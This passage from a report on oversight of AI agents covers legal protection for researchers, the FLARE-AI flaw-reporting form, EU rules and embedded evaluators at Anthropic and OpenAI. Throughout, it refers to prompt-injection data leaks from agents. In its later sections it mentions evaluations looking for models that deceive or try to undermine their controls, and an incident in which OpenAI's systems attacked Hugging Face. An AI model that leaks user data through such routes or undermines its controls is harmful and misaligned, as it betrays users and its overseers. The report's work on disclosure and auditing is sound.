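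The promise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. This is a serious gap for agents, which exist to connect one company's software to another's. OpenAI can't authorise tests of Gmail, where Radware's attack began, and Cursor can't authorise tests of Jira. A careful researcher would need compatible promises from every company whose systems the test involves.

A voluntary promise also comes with the vendor's conditions. Anthropic's policy makes testing safer but publishing riskier, because the company withdraws its protection from researchers who publish without its written confirmation. As a possible solution, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that lawmakers as well as developers create safe harbours. These would cover only people who follow established good practice, so that nobody escapes liability for real damage. Portugal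 did something similar for security research in general when it amended its cybercrime law in December 2025. A statute of that kind protects researchers even when the vendor is annoyed with them.

### Why one leak may concern several companies

Protection from lawsuits doesn't ensure that a report reaches the people who can act on it. Google might have kept the same leaks out of Antigravity if it had received a copy of Rehberger's May 2025 report to Windsurf, but Rehberger couldn't have known that Google would license Windsurf's code.

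A researcher who finds a flaw in an agent usually sees only the product she tested, but the flaw may also involve other products. Several products may run on the same model, so if the model obeys a certain kind of hidden instruction, all of them may be at risk. Different products may also copy the same unsafe design, such as loading images from any address a model writes. A single leak may also pass through several companies' software, each of which could block it.

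Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. A company that has just fixed a flaw gains nothing from helping a rival fix it sooner. Reporting forms also vary widely in length, from 7 fields in OpenAI's security form to 53 in one run by MITRE. Only three of the 12 reporting systems surveyed accept anonymous reports, which matters to researchers worried about liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

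*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, published in 2025 by Longpre and a larger group, called for a standard form for reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies that accept all kinds of flaws and protect those who report them, and a shared centre to pass reports to everyone affected. Accepting more kinds of flaws means more reports that somebody must read, a burden curl's maintainers would recognise.

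### What FLARE-AI records and where it sends reports

Longpre and colleagues are trying to build the form and the distribution system, which they call FLARE-AI. They designed it with comments from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the CERT Coordination Center, and have put a demonstration version online.

The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already harmed someone, whether a person with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The third question comes early because possessing the evidence may be a crime, and the form directs those reporters to the proper authorities instead of accepting the material. The answers to the first two determine which questions follow, so someone reporting an assistant's mistake doesn't have to describe an attacker.

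The form has only six compulsory fields, though a thorough report can fill up to 30. Besides describing the flaw and its effects, the reporter can identify the product, model and version and explain how she accessed them. Those details would let Anthropic distinguish a fault in Claude from one in another company's editor that uses Claude. The form also suggests which of the vendor's policies the behaviour may break. Reporters can submit any kind of flaw, including leaks that involve no attacker, which a security team might reject.

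When the form is complete, the reporter can download the report and send it herself, in which case FLARE-AI keeps no copy, or she can choose recipients from a list of dozens of developers, security agencies and public databases. If she names a particular model, the software suggests which developer, coordinators and databases to notify. It writes the report in a standard machine-readable format, so recipients don't have to enter the details by hand.

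This would remove much of the tedious work. However, it would have identified Google as a recipient for the Windsurf leaks only if someone had entered the connection between the two products, which few people knew about in May 2025. A shared report also does not settle when the finder may publish. If five vendors receive the report and only one fixes its product in the first week, publishing then would expose the users of the other four.

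Each additional recipient also increases the chance that a report leaks before the flaw is fixed. If each had an independent 1% chance of leaking it early, sending it to 20 recipients would carry a risk of about 18%. When a flaw is still exposing private data, it makes sense to report it first to the companies that can fix it, and perhaps a coordinator, then to the public databases after the fix. FLARE-AI allows this because the reporter chooses the recipients.

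Longpre and colleagues have tested the form with researchers who used it to describe flaws they had already found. They have not yet measured whether it leads people to report more flaws or vendors to fix them faster. The form's success also depends on recipients reading the reports, so a better form would not have helped Rehberger with Windsurf, which did not answer his questions.

### What European rules require

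The EU has gone further than the United States in writing down how AI companies should treat outside testers. Its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused.

Under the chapter for the most powerful models, a signatory gives independent evaluators free access to the most capable released versions of its models, including the models' reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. It also promises not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing or publishing. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's confidential data, endanger public safety or use their findings as threats, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure can't delay publication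 by more than 30 business days, about six weeks, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing the findings would seriously increase the danger.

The time limit is the most valuable part for researchers, and it is much stricter than the open-ended wait in Anthropic's own bounty rules. But the Code's protection is for evaluators who study systemic risks. The four that every signatory must assess are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. A researcher who shows that Claude can reveal a user's home city to a website is not clearly studying any of these, so she may still have to rely on the bounty rules.

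The Cyber Resilience Act deals more with the flaws researchers find than with the researchers themselves. It applies to software and connected devices sold in the EU, along with any remote processing by the maker that the product needs to function. This includes a code editor like Cursor, but probably not a service that people use only through a website.

Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also tell affected users. These duties would have applied to hardly any of the leaks in Copilot, ChatGPT or the coding agents, even if they had happened after that date, because the vendors knew of no exploitation. A vendor that keeps poor logs is less likely to detect exploitation and therefore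 less likely to have to report it.

From December 2027, manufacturers must also provide a contact address for reports, have a policy on coordinated disclosure and publish information about the flaws they fix. If the Act had covered McHire, the contact address would have saved Carroll and Curry some guesswork. For Amazon Q, the duty to publish would have mattered more, because developers had to install the fix themselves. The Act places lighter duties on foundations that support open-source software, and those may be the duties that apply to OpenClaw. The Act does not stop manufacturers from suing researchers.

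### Auditors with access to the inside

Even complete legal protection would not give Radware access to OpenAI's logs. Brundage and colleagues call assessments based on public products valuable but insufficient. They propose audits in which independent experts check a company's claims using confidential information, including models, training records, internal documents and interviews with staff. They compare these auditors to accountants, who examine a firm's private books and publish an opinion that investors can use.

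The paper defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which it describes as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information the company supplies. At the second, which it recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more and rely less on the company's word. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, but at the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

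These audits would cover theft of user data, among other risks, so an auditor could ask how a company stores the credentials for its customers' mailboxes. The Drift thefts exploited this kind of weakness in credential storage. But the proposal is for companies that develop the most capable models, and Salesloft was not one of them.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests shortly before release come too late for problems that arise during training or inside the company. It also argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself, for example on whether the company's monitoring covers every use. The Copilot and ChatGPT cases support this second point for privacy risks.

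### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members have company laptops and desks, and can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. It compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks.

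Two days before the announcement, Stan (2026) reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI had both wanted significant control over what evaluators could say, out of concern for trade secrets. In the end, Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories. Among these categories, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) mentions customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

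METR's first large report under these conditions shows that even narrow categories of redaction can remove a lot of important evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

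METR disagreed publicly with Anthropic even though some material was redacted. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can see METR's conclusions but have to trust it for much of the reasoning. By contrast, other researchers can check a published attack on ChatGPT by trying it themselves.

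More access seems to mean more redaction. Early in the year, METR studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, except where noted, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. By November, reporting with inside access to one company, METR could no longer make a similar statement. The two reports had different subjects, which may explain part of the change.

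*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many friends at AI companies, and because Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR discloses that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees, and that some of its people have strong social ties to such employees, which might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

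The comparison with banks is weakest on authority, because bank examiners are there by law and do not need the bank's goodwill. METR is more financially independent than most accountants. It takes no payment from Anthropic and no donations from AI companies or their staff, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). But an organisation that wants to be invited back may soften its criticism. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and a body to supervise the auditors.

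### Four pilots at OpenAI

Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have employee-like access at OpenAI as well. The first arrangements, described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, are more limited. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each examine a defined subject. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

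Transluce has six weeks, beginning in early December, to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce staff approved by OpenAI can study a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and read the models' raw reasoning, which OpenAI withholds from the public. Transluce can ask for more access during the review, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

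Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger team, six people for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo may talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, it must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that staff interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. She also objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

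| Who | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with an ordinary account | The finished product | None, unless the researcher wants a bounty or the vendor's legal promise |
| METR at Anthropic | About the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors | Anthropic can redact set categories but cannot block a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions; staff statements need its confirmation or independent proof |
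| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it by other means. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that her team had known of a fault for months. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and no document supported it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how that limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over the facts that outsiders most lack.

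Transluce cannot publicly report results from internal-only models, so the public would not learn from its report about a problem that appeared only in an unreleased model. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above the company's managers.

Goodfire will instead analyse the inner workings of models for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published as the work proceeds. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

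The four OpenAI assessments cover how models behave during training and inside the company, not leaks of customers' data. That focus is understandable after OpenAI's own systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face earlier in the year. But people with this kind of access could answer questions that the researchers who found the leaks could not. They could check OpenAI's logs for any use of ShadowLeak before August 2025, or find out when Anthropic first knew of the leak that Ayush Paul reported. Anthropic's right to redact customer data need not prevent this, because a date or a count of affected accounts would not identify anyone.
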